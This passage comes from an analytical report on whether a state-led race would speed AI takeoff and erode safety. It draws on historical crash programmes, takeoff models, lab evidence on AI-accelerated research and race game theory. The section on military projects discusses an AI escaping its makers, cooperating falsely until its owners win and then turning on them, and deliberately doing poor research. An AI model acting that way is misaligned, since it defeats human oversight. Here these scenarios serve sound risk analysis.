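Secrecy helped the Manhattan Project by letting Groves spend money without a public argument. In 1944, congressional leaders gave the project effectively unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about it. But the system for hiding purchases delayed supplies to Los Alamos, and because the work was kept secret even from other parts of the government, useful ideas could go unnoticed.

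Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from the bomb project, but a Navy physicist, Philip Abelson, was developing another way to enrich uranium. Groves was not following the work closely until J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, wrote to him about it in April 1944. Groves then ordered a large plant using Abelson's method and gave the builders ninety days to get it running. The project took up the method late partly because of secrecy and partly because two of its leaders had looked at the method in 1942 and thought it would take too long.

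Duplication did more harm in the Soviet Moon programme than in the Manhattan Project, which could pay for several routes at once and later combine their results. The Soviet programme split a smaller budget between organisations that had little wish to cooperate. Rival design bureaus worked on separate lunar projects, and Sergei Korolev, chief designer of the N1 rocket, fell out with the country's leading maker of rocket engines over which fuel to use. The government also did not commit to a landing until 1964, three years after Kennedy.

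### Races that one side only imagined

According to Belfield, German leaders gave up on a full atomic bomb programme in June 1942, six months before Roosevelt committed the United States to building a bomb by approving the full-scale plants. They expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and raw materials elsewhere. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist in the German programme, also could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere.

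The Americans did not know this. Gosling writes that their fears lasted until an intelligence mission investigated the German programme in 1944. By then the Manhattan Project was spending about $100 million a month, and it carried on with Japan as the likely target.

Belfield concludes that scientists who thought they were protecting the world from Hitler mainly made a dangerous technology arrive sooner. One of these scientists, Leo Szilárd, had helped Einstein draft his letter to Roosevelt. In July 1945 Szilárd and about 70 colleagues petitioned for limits on using the bomb against Japan.

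The decision to start a bomb programme is easier to defend than Belfield suggests. Scientists in Berlin had discovered fission, and part of a major German institute had been set aside for uranium research. Given what a German bomb would have meant, even a small chance of one was a good reason to begin. The Americans are harder to defend for taking so long to discover that Germany was not racing, and for changing so little once they knew.

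The "missile gap" was a similar mistake. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many American officials feared that it would soon have enough long-range missiles to destroy the American bomber force in a surprise attack. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, worked on preventing such an attack. In his account, which Belfield quotes, intelligence agencies in 1958 expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred of these missiles, almost certainly by 1960 or 1961. In 1961 Ellsberg learned that it had four, while the United States had about forty. An official estimate that September was 10 to 25 launchers, still far below the forecast.

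Belfield thinks the scare brought long-range missiles forward by around five years. This probably overstates its effect on the technology, because the United States had already tested such a missile, unsuccessfully, in June 1957, four months before Sputnik. The scare better explains how quickly the country built up its missile force.

He gives other examples. In the mid-1950s American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of over 2,500. The Soviet Union had only 30 of its main new type in 1956. In the 1970s the Soviet Union assumed that the Americans were secretly keeping their biological weapons, when in fact they had destroyed them. It then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Governments can also underestimate their rivals. Americans once expected the Soviet Union to need ten years to build an atomic bomb,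 but it took four.

Belfield worries that people who now warn about AI could make Szilárd's mistake and support a rush to AGI because they wrongly think a rival is close. His main advice is to find out whether there is a race before joining it. Spy satellites helped disprove the missile gap because missile sites are large and hard to hide, but a photograph of a data centre does not show how capable the models inside are.

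### Which features carry over to AI

The Moon race was safer than a race to superintelligence in several ways. Everyone could recognise a Moon landing, but two governments racing to superintelligence could each think they were behind and keep accelerating. The American programme's worst accident was also public, and NASA had to explain it to Congress. The Soviet government hid the failures of its N1 Moon rocket for years, and a state AI project could hide its failures too.

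The United States could also tolerate reaching the Moon second. The officials who proposed Apollo to Kennedy justified it as a way to win prestige, and Vice President Lyndon Johnson thought going to the Moon was worthwhile even if the Soviet Union got there first. A government that expects superintelligence to give its rival a decisive advantage would not tolerate coming second, which makes AI much more like the atomic bomb in this respect.

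The United States could end the Apollo programme once it had won the race to the Moon. Apollo's funding peaked three years before the first landing, and the last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972. Nuclear competition continued long after Hiroshima, and AI competition would probably continue too, because companies and armies would have many uses for each improvement.

The low military stakes also made it easier to suggest cooperation. In September 1963 Kennedy proposed a joint American and Soviet mission to the Moon. The Soviet Union did not take up the offer, and Kennedy was killed two months later. Congress, where some members wanted the race to continue, barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without its consent.

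The methods that saved time carry over better to AI. Several AI labs already pursue different approaches in parallel, and companies order chips and build data centres before they know exactly which models will use them. A state could go further by combining the labs' staff and computing power, or by giving them first claim on electricity and chips. But money alone might add less than it did in 1942 or 1961. Belfield calculated that a project that took the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak would cost about $84 billion a year. American companies already spend more than that on data centres, so advocates of a Manhattan Project for AGI need to explain what the government would add.

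How much a crash programme can shorten a project also depends on the kind of obstacle that remains. Low's group said in 1961 that reaching the Moon required no breakthrough. Money and priority are very good at removing shortages and letting engineers try several designs at once. If superintelligence still depends on an idea that nobody has had, a government can pay more people to look for it but cannot set a date for finding it.

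## How a race could make takeoff faster

A government might find new ideas faster by giving more computing power to AI systems that search for them. The time saved would depend on how much AI speeds up AI research and on what still slows that research down.

### How AI research speeds itself up

Researchers at a frontier lab think of improvements, write code to try them, run experiments on large numbers of chips, and train a new model using whatever worked. AI that can do some of this work shortens the cycle, and the new model can do a little more in the next cycle. Rendall and colleagues note that the feedback could extend to hardware, because AI could also help design better chips and produce more of them.

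In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of the research group Forethought distinguish feedback through software from feedback through chip design and chip production. Software feedback is the quickest, since a lab can use a better algorithm without building anything. Governments can do least to speed it up, because the labs employ most of the people who understand it. They can help more with hardware, by paying for factories and power stations and waiving planning rules. But a chip factory takes years to build, so a takeoff driven by software could be over before the new chips arrived.

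In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the speed of takeoff as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If AI does all the research, the effort is proportional to its intelligence. In that case, if recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance doubles every time intelligence doubles, intelligence grows by the same amount in each period. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Much of the disagreement about takeoff is about which of these cases is closest to the truth.

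A race increases optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving an AI, but not always by much. Bostrom included effort from the project's staff, the rest of the world and the AI itself. He used the term "crossover" for the point where the AI begins to contribute most of that effort. Before the crossover, hiring thousands of engineers could make a large difference. Once AI does 90 percent of the work, doubling the human staff adds only 10 percent to the total. Computing power stays useful for longer, because with more of it, more copies of the AI can work at once and run more experiments.

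### A model of takeoff

Nobody can measure optimisation power or recalcitrance directly. Gan, whose model of three racing companies gave an 18-month takeoff, uses quantities that are somewhat easier to count:

rate of capability gain = φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^ε

| Term | Meaning | Value in the model | What a state could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F* | Capability of the best model | Rises from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI | Change it only through the other terms |
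| φ(*F*) | Productivity of research done with AI of that capability | Rises tenfold during takeoff | Little, except make labs share their methods |
| *x* | Share of computing power used for capability research | 50 percent | Move chips away from customers or safety research, or set the share to zero in a pause |
| *K* | Total computing power | Doubles every six months | Buy chips, combine labs, or give data centres priority for electricity |
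| ε | How strongly research speed responds to computing power | One half | Very little |

The term φ(*F*) represents the feedback, in which more capable AI makes research more productive and so raises capability faster. With ε at one half, a lab needs four times the computing power to do research twice as fast. A lab uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers.

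Gan took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project and assumed the values of ε, the growth of computing power and the tenfold rise in productivity. These values describe a scenario, not measurements from any lab, and different assumptions would give a different takeoff.

Changing the values in the equation shows how much each part contributes. If research productivity stayed at its starting level because better AI did not speed up research, takeoff would last about 30 months. If the feedback from better AI to faster research operated but computing power stopped growing, takeoff would last about 32 months. In this scenario, a state that could keep the supply of chips growing would therefore have about as much influence on takeoff as the feedback. Both figures are this report's own calculations from the model.

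### How much time a state could save

Whatever the pace, a lab has to do the same total amount of research to get from the first milestone to the last. Gan uses this to compare a lab's takeoff with the 18-month case:

e^(γ*T*) = 1 + (*x*₀/*x*)^ε × (e^(γ*T*₀) − 1)

Here *T* is the length of takeoff in months when a lab uses the share *x* of its computing power for research, *T*₀ is 18 months and *x*₀ is 50 percent. γ is the growth rate of research capacity, which doubles every year because computing power quadruples and ε takes its square root. The left side is therefore the factor by which research capacity grows during takeoff, which is 2^1.5, or 2.83, in the base case.

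If a lab cuts its research share to 25 percent, *x*₀/*x* is 2 and its square root is 1.41. The right side becomes 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or about 3.59. Capacity that doubles every year takes 22.1 months to grow by that factor. Halving the research share adds only about four months because the lab's computing power keeps growing during that time.

The model multiplies starting computing power by research share, so doubling either has the same effect. The formula can therefore also show what a state would gain by supplying more chips.

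| Change at the start of takeoff | Length of takeoff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Half the research share | 22.1 months | Gan |
| No change | 18 months | Gan, from the AI Futures Project's example |
| Research share raised to 95 percent | 14.6 months | Gan |
| Twice the computing power | 14.4 months | Own calculation |
| Four times the computing power | 11.2 months | Own calculation |
| Ten times the computing power | 7.9 months | Own calculation |

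Each doubling of computing power saves a little less time than the last and costs twice as much. A tenfold increase would also be very hard in a country whose companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. But a government could quickly increase its leading project's computing power without making more chips. If it combined three equal labs, takeoff would last about 12.5 months according to the formula. If the combined project also stopped serving customers and put 95 percent of its computing power into research, takeoff would last just under 10 months.

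These savings are probably overestimated. The formula leaves out the disruption of merging rival companies and the independent ideas rival teams might have had. Its results also depend heavily on ε, which nobody has measured for AI at this level. If ε is one quarter and the base case still takes 18 months, ten times the computing power shortens takeoff to 11.2 months instead of 7.9. A government that assumed the higher value of ε could spend heavily and gain much less than it expected.

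### Unused computing power

A race could also make takeoff slower by starting it before many chips are available, when the compute overhang would be smaller. A compute overhang is computing power that current AI development doesn't use but that a lab could turn to research at short notice. The chips don't have to be idle. A lab with many customers already has a kind of overhang, because it could use the chips that serve them for research instead.

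Suppose a race produces better ideas, so that takeoff starts a year early, but doesn't increase the supply of chips. In the scenario, labs would then start with a quarter of the computing power they would have had a year later. Takeoff would be slower, lasting about 26.6 months instead of 18 by Gan's formula, but it would still finish about three months sooner than without the race. To keep takeoff at 18 months, the race would also have to quadruple the supply of chips available at the earlier start date.

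A race should make takeoff faster if states mainly build data centres, but if they mainly fund research into new algorithms, takeoff could start earlier and last longer. Past crash programmes paid for factories and rockets as well as research, which suggests that a race would bring forward some data centre construction and some algorithm research.

A pause can make the takeoff that follows it faster if chips continue to accumulate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) shows that a lab starting its takeoff a year late could follow the original 18-month path with one eighth of its computing power instead of one half, and spend the rest on safety research. A government afraid of losing a race would be tempted to use the full half anyway. Takeoff would then last 11.2 months instead of 18, the same as with four times the computing power, and the year's pause would delay the end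 of takeoff by only about five months.

This objection is serious for a pause that limits only research, but much weaker for one that also restricts chip purchases. The pause also need not be wasted time, because researchers could use the year to study the AI that already exists, as Gan's lab does when it uses its spare computing power for safety.

### Whether military projects have an advantage

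Turchin and Denkenberger expect takeoff to be faster in military projects because people would help the AI at every stage of becoming superintelligent and could restart it if it halted. An AI that turned on its makers early would have to escape from them while redesigning itself, and these tasks conflict. Escaping favours a small, agile program that pays attention to the outside world, while self-improvement favours a larger program that spends a long time working on itself.

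Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI whose owners help it gain power should improve faster and more smoothly, and would have fewer enemies. They argue that the owners most likely to help are those who want power over the outside world themselves, and that these are probably military. If many teams compete, the winner would therefore tend to be a military project whose people and AI pursue power together.

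The first half of this argument is plausible, because engineers who want a system to succeed can repair its faults. But the argument compares an AI whose makers help it with one that is fighting its makers, and companies can help their AIs too. The frontier labs already want their models to help build better ones, and they don't need to seek world domination to want that. If cooperation speeds up takeoff, it should help civilian labs as much as armies.

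The second half requires armed forces to be able to build such an AI. Turchin and Denkenberger concede that militaries have rarely invested in fundamental research, and that companies and universities were leading the AI race in 2018. They suggest that a company like Google might be the best place for such a project. But they argue that states can seize a promising line of research and accelerate it with money and concentrated effort, as they did with nuclear, rocket and computer technology in the 1940s. This is a good argument that states can supply resources, but the desire for power does not strengthen it.

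Military ownership would speed up takeoff mainly because an army has no paying customers. It could put nearly all of its computing power into research without having to justify this to shareholders. In Gan's scenario, that would save a little over three months. A company that expected superintelligence soon might make the same choice, but it would have to give up revenue that pays for its chips.

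Turchin and Denkenberger's argument also requires the AI to cooperate sincerely at least until its owners have won, though they think it could turn on its owners afterwards. An AI with different aims might do poor research well before its owners won, and researchers who could not trust its results would have to check them. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thought it plausible that problems of "epistemics and alignment" would hold back even the full automation of coding. A project that neglected these problems to save time could end up with a slower takeoff.

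Turchin and Denkenberger argue more convincingly that when rivals are close together, a team that learns another team's AI has begun to improve itself may start the process with its own AI before it is ready. They also expect an arms race to encourage the riskiest methods of self-improvement, which might speed up progress but might also make the AI fail or halt. Shortcuts delayed the Soviet Moon programme in much the same way.

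### What secrecy would slow down

Racing states would probably share less research, which would slow followers most. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country six months behind the leader, which at first gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion and the rest from its own research. If secrecy stopped diffusion completely, the follower's initial pace would drop by about four fifths. Gan derived the 81 percent from assumptions about how far behind the follower is and how quickly it could catch up, so it is not a measurement of how much China learns from the United States.

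In this model, the leader loses nothing from secrecy because it learns nothing from the follower. Real labs read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's open-source models, so secrecy would probably slow the leader too. A government could limit this slowdown by making its own labs share their methods with each other but not with foreigners. However, it would be difficult to keep those methods secret without the kind of internal barriers that kept the Manhattan Project from noticing the Navy's work on uranium.

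Secrecy may also fail. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues expected that if an American company soon built an AI able to replace human researchers, China could probably steal the recipe for training it, and perhaps the model itself. A successful theft would speed up the follower with very little effort on its part. Takeoff in the leading country could then be unusually fast without leaving its rival far behind.

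### Why takeoff might still be slow

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) that predictions of explosive self-improvement rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth. Good ideas tend to become harder to find as a field advances, or in Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance rises. Bottlenecks can also limit progress. If a lab spends half its time thinking and coding and half waiting for experiments, AI that did all the thinking and coding instantly would only double the lab's speed.

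Computing power could matter so much in a race because more chips would shorten some of the waiting, though they would not remove every delay. A large training run takes time, and the new model cannot help with research until it exists. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead began to include this delay in their forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), which made very fast takeoffs less likely in those forecasts. To allow for obstacles that their model had missed, Halstead also set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI in a quarter of his simulations.

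The forecasters also made adjustments toward a faster takeoff, because their model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and production. Lifland shortened his own forecast, and Halstead limited some of his longest takeoffs. This hardware feedback makes a takeoff of many years less likely. A takeoff of a few weeks is also less likely, because training runs and some other steps have to happen in order.

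Rendall and colleagues take the sceptics' point about procurement and production partly from the political scientist James Fearon. The point is a good reason to doubt that a clever AI could transform an army or an economy overnight, but it is a weaker objection to fast takeoff, which needs only enough hardware to train and run the AI. AI capability could rise very quickly in data centres while armed forces changed slowly.

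Others expect much faster change. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also of Forethought, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow it down. Rendall and colleagues cite Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), among other works, on how improvements in AI could rapidly reinforce each other. They also report a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

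The survey measures opinion, and overall technological progress is different from progress in AI. Thorstad's point about ideas is harder to answer from theory alone, because the feedback can exist but be too weak to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ones. Labs' current experience is better evidence.

### Evidence from the labs

Early estimates of how much AI helps its own developers varied widely. A study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that AI made coders between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this estimate was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported speed-up in coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, according to the AI Futures Project.

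Staff may be poor judges of their own speed. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that the risks from automated research were low, and thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence (METR, 2026). It criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and its own earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

METR then spent eleven weeks between August and October examining research at Anthropic. Its staff looked at internal data on models, computing power and employment, and interviewed about fifteen people. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

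Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the main measure, an Anthropic version of an index that combines many benchmarks, were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

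Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including models from other companies gave 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply well to messier work. Outsiders cannot check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

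Even so, the result is much stronger evidence than a staff survey, and it surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz also explains that outsiders could miss the change if they saw only the scores of public models, which could look like a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend.

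Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on training compute as well as methods, so if only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments does not change, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or about four to nine times.

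Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which makes new ones harder to find. Cotra therefore estimates that Anthropic's researchers are now getting roughly ten times as much done, close to the twelvefold increase that staff report informally. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. It assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, and the staff's figure has the usual weaknesses of informal reports.

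AI that lets researchers work ten times faster helps more than hiring ten times as many people, because large teams have to divide and coordinate their work. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the acceleration in her estimate by hiring any number of people. A state that recruited scientists for a crash programme, as the Manhattan Project did, might therefore add little to a lab that already has such AI. Providing more computing power for experiments would probably help much more.

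Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speedup by November 2026 at less than 4 percent. The new estimate was the biggest reason they moved their forecast for AI that can replace the best human researchers to 2027. Their simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched METR's result.

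They acknowledge that they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors. Most of these methods also extrapolate from a short recent trend. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also removed that analysis from the published report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

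All this acceleration happened in a commercial lab, without a state crash programme. It is good evidence that the feedback in Gan's model exists, but not that rivalry between governments strengthens it. If the feedback is already strong, a government can also shorten takeoff by less. If takeoff would otherwise last nine months instead of 18, doubling the computing power in Gan's formula shortens it by 2.2 months instead of 3.6. Losing those weeks could still matter a great deal, because much of the danger may come near the end of takeoff.

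A short takeoff would leave little time to organise a crash programme. In Gan's base case, the whole takeoff lasts about as long as NASA took to choose a route to the Moon. A government that waited for clear signs of takeoff could do little more than combine labs and reassign existing chips. To have a larger effect, it would have to build data centres and power stations while still unsure whether a takeoff was coming.

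## Why racing states may cut safety work

A government short of chips and staff could take some from safety research, but might save less time than it hopes. In Gan's model, if a lab moved all its safety computing power to capability research, an 18-month takeoff would be only about two weeks shorter. A state could probably save more time by skipping tests, or by using a system before its researchers understood it.

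Rendall and colleagues think that officials in a race might tolerate a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. A government can regulate its own companies to stop them from undercutting each other on safety, but nobody can easily regulate rival governments.

Most research on this problem uses game theory. The models are useful for working out when a state gains by cutting safety work. They cannot measure how dangerous a real AI race would be, because nobody knows the right numbers to put into them.

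### A model of cutting corners

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

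µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 1, that equals the whole difference between the weakest possible team and the strongest. If µ is 10, cutting corners helps only a team that is already close to the front.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how bad that outcome is for the team. At *e* = 0 the team does not care which team builds a safe AI, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

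Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium under different assumptions about what the teams know. If no team knows any capability, even its own, all of them are in the same position. They choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*, so the expected gain is ε*es*/µ. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

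*es*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', a strong team will probably win anyway, so it has less to gain by cutting safety. Gain and cost now balance when *es*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is how much safety rises with each unit of capability. Solving this gives a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). With two teams and *e* = 1, a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a team with 0.2 chooses only 0.1.

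If everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. When the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to *s* − Δ to catch up. Winning at that level is worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up stops competing when these values are equal, which gives *s* = Δ/*e*.

Averaging the danger, 1 − *s*, over all the capabilities the winner might have gives the risk of disaster.

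| What teams know | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*) |
| Their own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) |

Safety cannot go above 1, so the risk formulas change once µ is large. With no information, the risk is zero when µ is at least *en*. With private information, the risk is (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n*/((*n* + 1)µ^*n*) when µ is at least *en* − *e* + 1. With public information, the formula gains the further term (µ − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*) when µ is at least *e*.

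For two teams, the formulas give these risks:

| What teams know | *e* = 1, µ = 1 | *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | *e* = 1, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Their own capability | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

These figures are high partly because, in this model, a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. The differences between them are more informative. Risk falls as enmity decreases and as skill matters more. Extra teams usually raise it. With *e* and µ both at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0.50 to 0.80 when teams have no information, and from 0.67 to 0.83 in the other two cases. The exception is a race with private information and a high µ, where more teams make it less likely that a weak and reckless one wins.

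### Why knowing more can raise the risk

If two teams have capabilities of 0.80 and 0.75, with *e* at 0.5 and µ at 1, the risk of disaster depends on what they know about each other's capability and their own. If neither team knows either capability, both choose full safety, so there is no risk. If each knows only its own, the stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.53, which leaves a 47 percent risk. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader sees that its rival is close behind and lowers its safety level to 0.10, which raises the risk to 90 percent.

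Public information about the teams' capabilities makes close races more dangerous, but it makes a race safer when one team is far ahead. If the weaker team's capability is 0.20, public information lets the leader choose full safety, because the other team cannot catch up. With private information, the leader does not know how weak the other team is, so the risk stays at 47 percent.

In this model, complete ignorance is never less safe than the alternatives. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to that state, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. Labs today have a much better idea of how their systems will improve with more computing power. If the model is right, some of the safety that came from ignorance has already been lost.

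Spying can reveal a rival's capability or transfer it. Watching a rival makes private information public. By the formulas, this lowers the average risk from 56 to 42 percent when enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1, but raises it from 33 to 42 percent when enmity is 1 and µ is 2. Stealing a rival's methods also narrows the gap. If enmity is 1 and a theft that both sides know about cuts the leader's advantage from 0.4 to 0.1, the risk rises from 60 to 90 percent.

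Theft is probably the more realistic worry. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) reports that stealing trained models or the secrets behind them was among the most common events in its war games about an AI race. Players in a game risk nothing by stealing, but Soviet spies did steal secrets from the Manhattan Project.

Openness in an overt race should help while one state is far ahead, but do harm once the race is close. Even a safety warning can reveal progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that finds evidence of a dangerous capability in its own AI. Publishing the evidence helps others defend themselves, but it also suggests to a competitor that the lab is ahead, and the competitor may speed up. The most advanced labs have the most to lose from this, so in the model they stay silent more often.

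Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should keep their capabilities secret when enmity is high or skill matters a lot. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. They also assume that teams with private information have accurate beliefs about the range of rivals they might face. American officials lacked such beliefs during the missile gap, and secrecy is much less attractive if states assume the worst when they don't know what their rivals have.

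### When a small lead decides the race

The strongest team always wins in the 2013 model, although real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up for two states but make the result uncertain. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, then

chance that state 1 wins = 1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

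The decisiveness of the race, *m*, determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 73 percent when it is 10 and 99 percent when it is 50. As *m* goes to infinity, the results approach those of the 2013 model.

Higher decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting safety then raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether public information makes the race safer than private information does. In the main example, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information is safer until decisiveness (*m*) reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

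They expect decisiveness to be low when nobody knows which ideas will work, and high when a new technology builds on an existing one. AI seems to be moving towards the second case, since labs can improve their models fairly predictably with more computing power and known methods. If so, openness about capabilities would have been most useful early on, and could become dangerous just as governments start to pay attention.

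Emery-Xu and colleagues support the model with historical cases of varying quality. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates were much better, and the United States was spending heavily and accepting more risk. This fits the idea that decisiveness encourages risk, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941.

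The missile gap is an example of what happens when a state wrongly thinks it is far behind. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He may have hoped to discourage the Americans, but by 1965 they had built more than 1,000 missiles. The case is good evidence that secrecy and bluffing can provoke an arms build-up. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a state can build many missiles without building them carelessly.

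The paper classes the Space Race as dangerous because it was close and public. The Soviet launch of Sputnik made President Eisenhower speed up the American satellite programme. The paper uses South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme as its example of a safer, private race. But that programme mainly shows how secrecy can keep a race from starting, and a race already under way may behave differently.

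In another version of the model, the loser's precautions also matter, as they would if both states tested dangerous systems before one of them won. Both states then take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This version may describe AI better than the basic one, since the losing state's system could also escape control.

In these models, enmity is how much a state dreads losing to its rival. It may dread losing because the two are hostile, or because the technology is powerful enough to make any winner threatening. So the belief that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage could raise enmity between states that had been on tolerable terms. Regime type may also matter. If autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do, the model predicts that a democracy will cut its own safety work when it races an autocracy.

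A wide lead can also be dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model when a state uses a risky technology before learning to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind uses the technology only if it catches up. But when enmity is high, a larger gap raises the risk, according to the summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues. A state that is far behind may be desperate enough to gamble on the unsafe technology. The 2013 model rules this out by assuming that losing is never worse than a disaster.

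### Two kinds of dilemma

Many people who argue that an AI race is unavoidable treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint to a race. *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says the popular argument "if we do not build it, they will" assumes this structure, and disputes that the AI race has it.

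In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The game in which a false belief can start a race is one example.

One model can produce both games. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the extra danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

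(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. If *c* is larger than this gain, the game becomes a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

For example, let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be 0.3, so the left side is 1.6. The table gives one country's payoffs when the loss from danger is 1 and when it is 3.

| This country | Its rival | Payoff if *c* = 1 | Payoff if *c* = 3 |
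|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | Normal pace | 6 | 6 |
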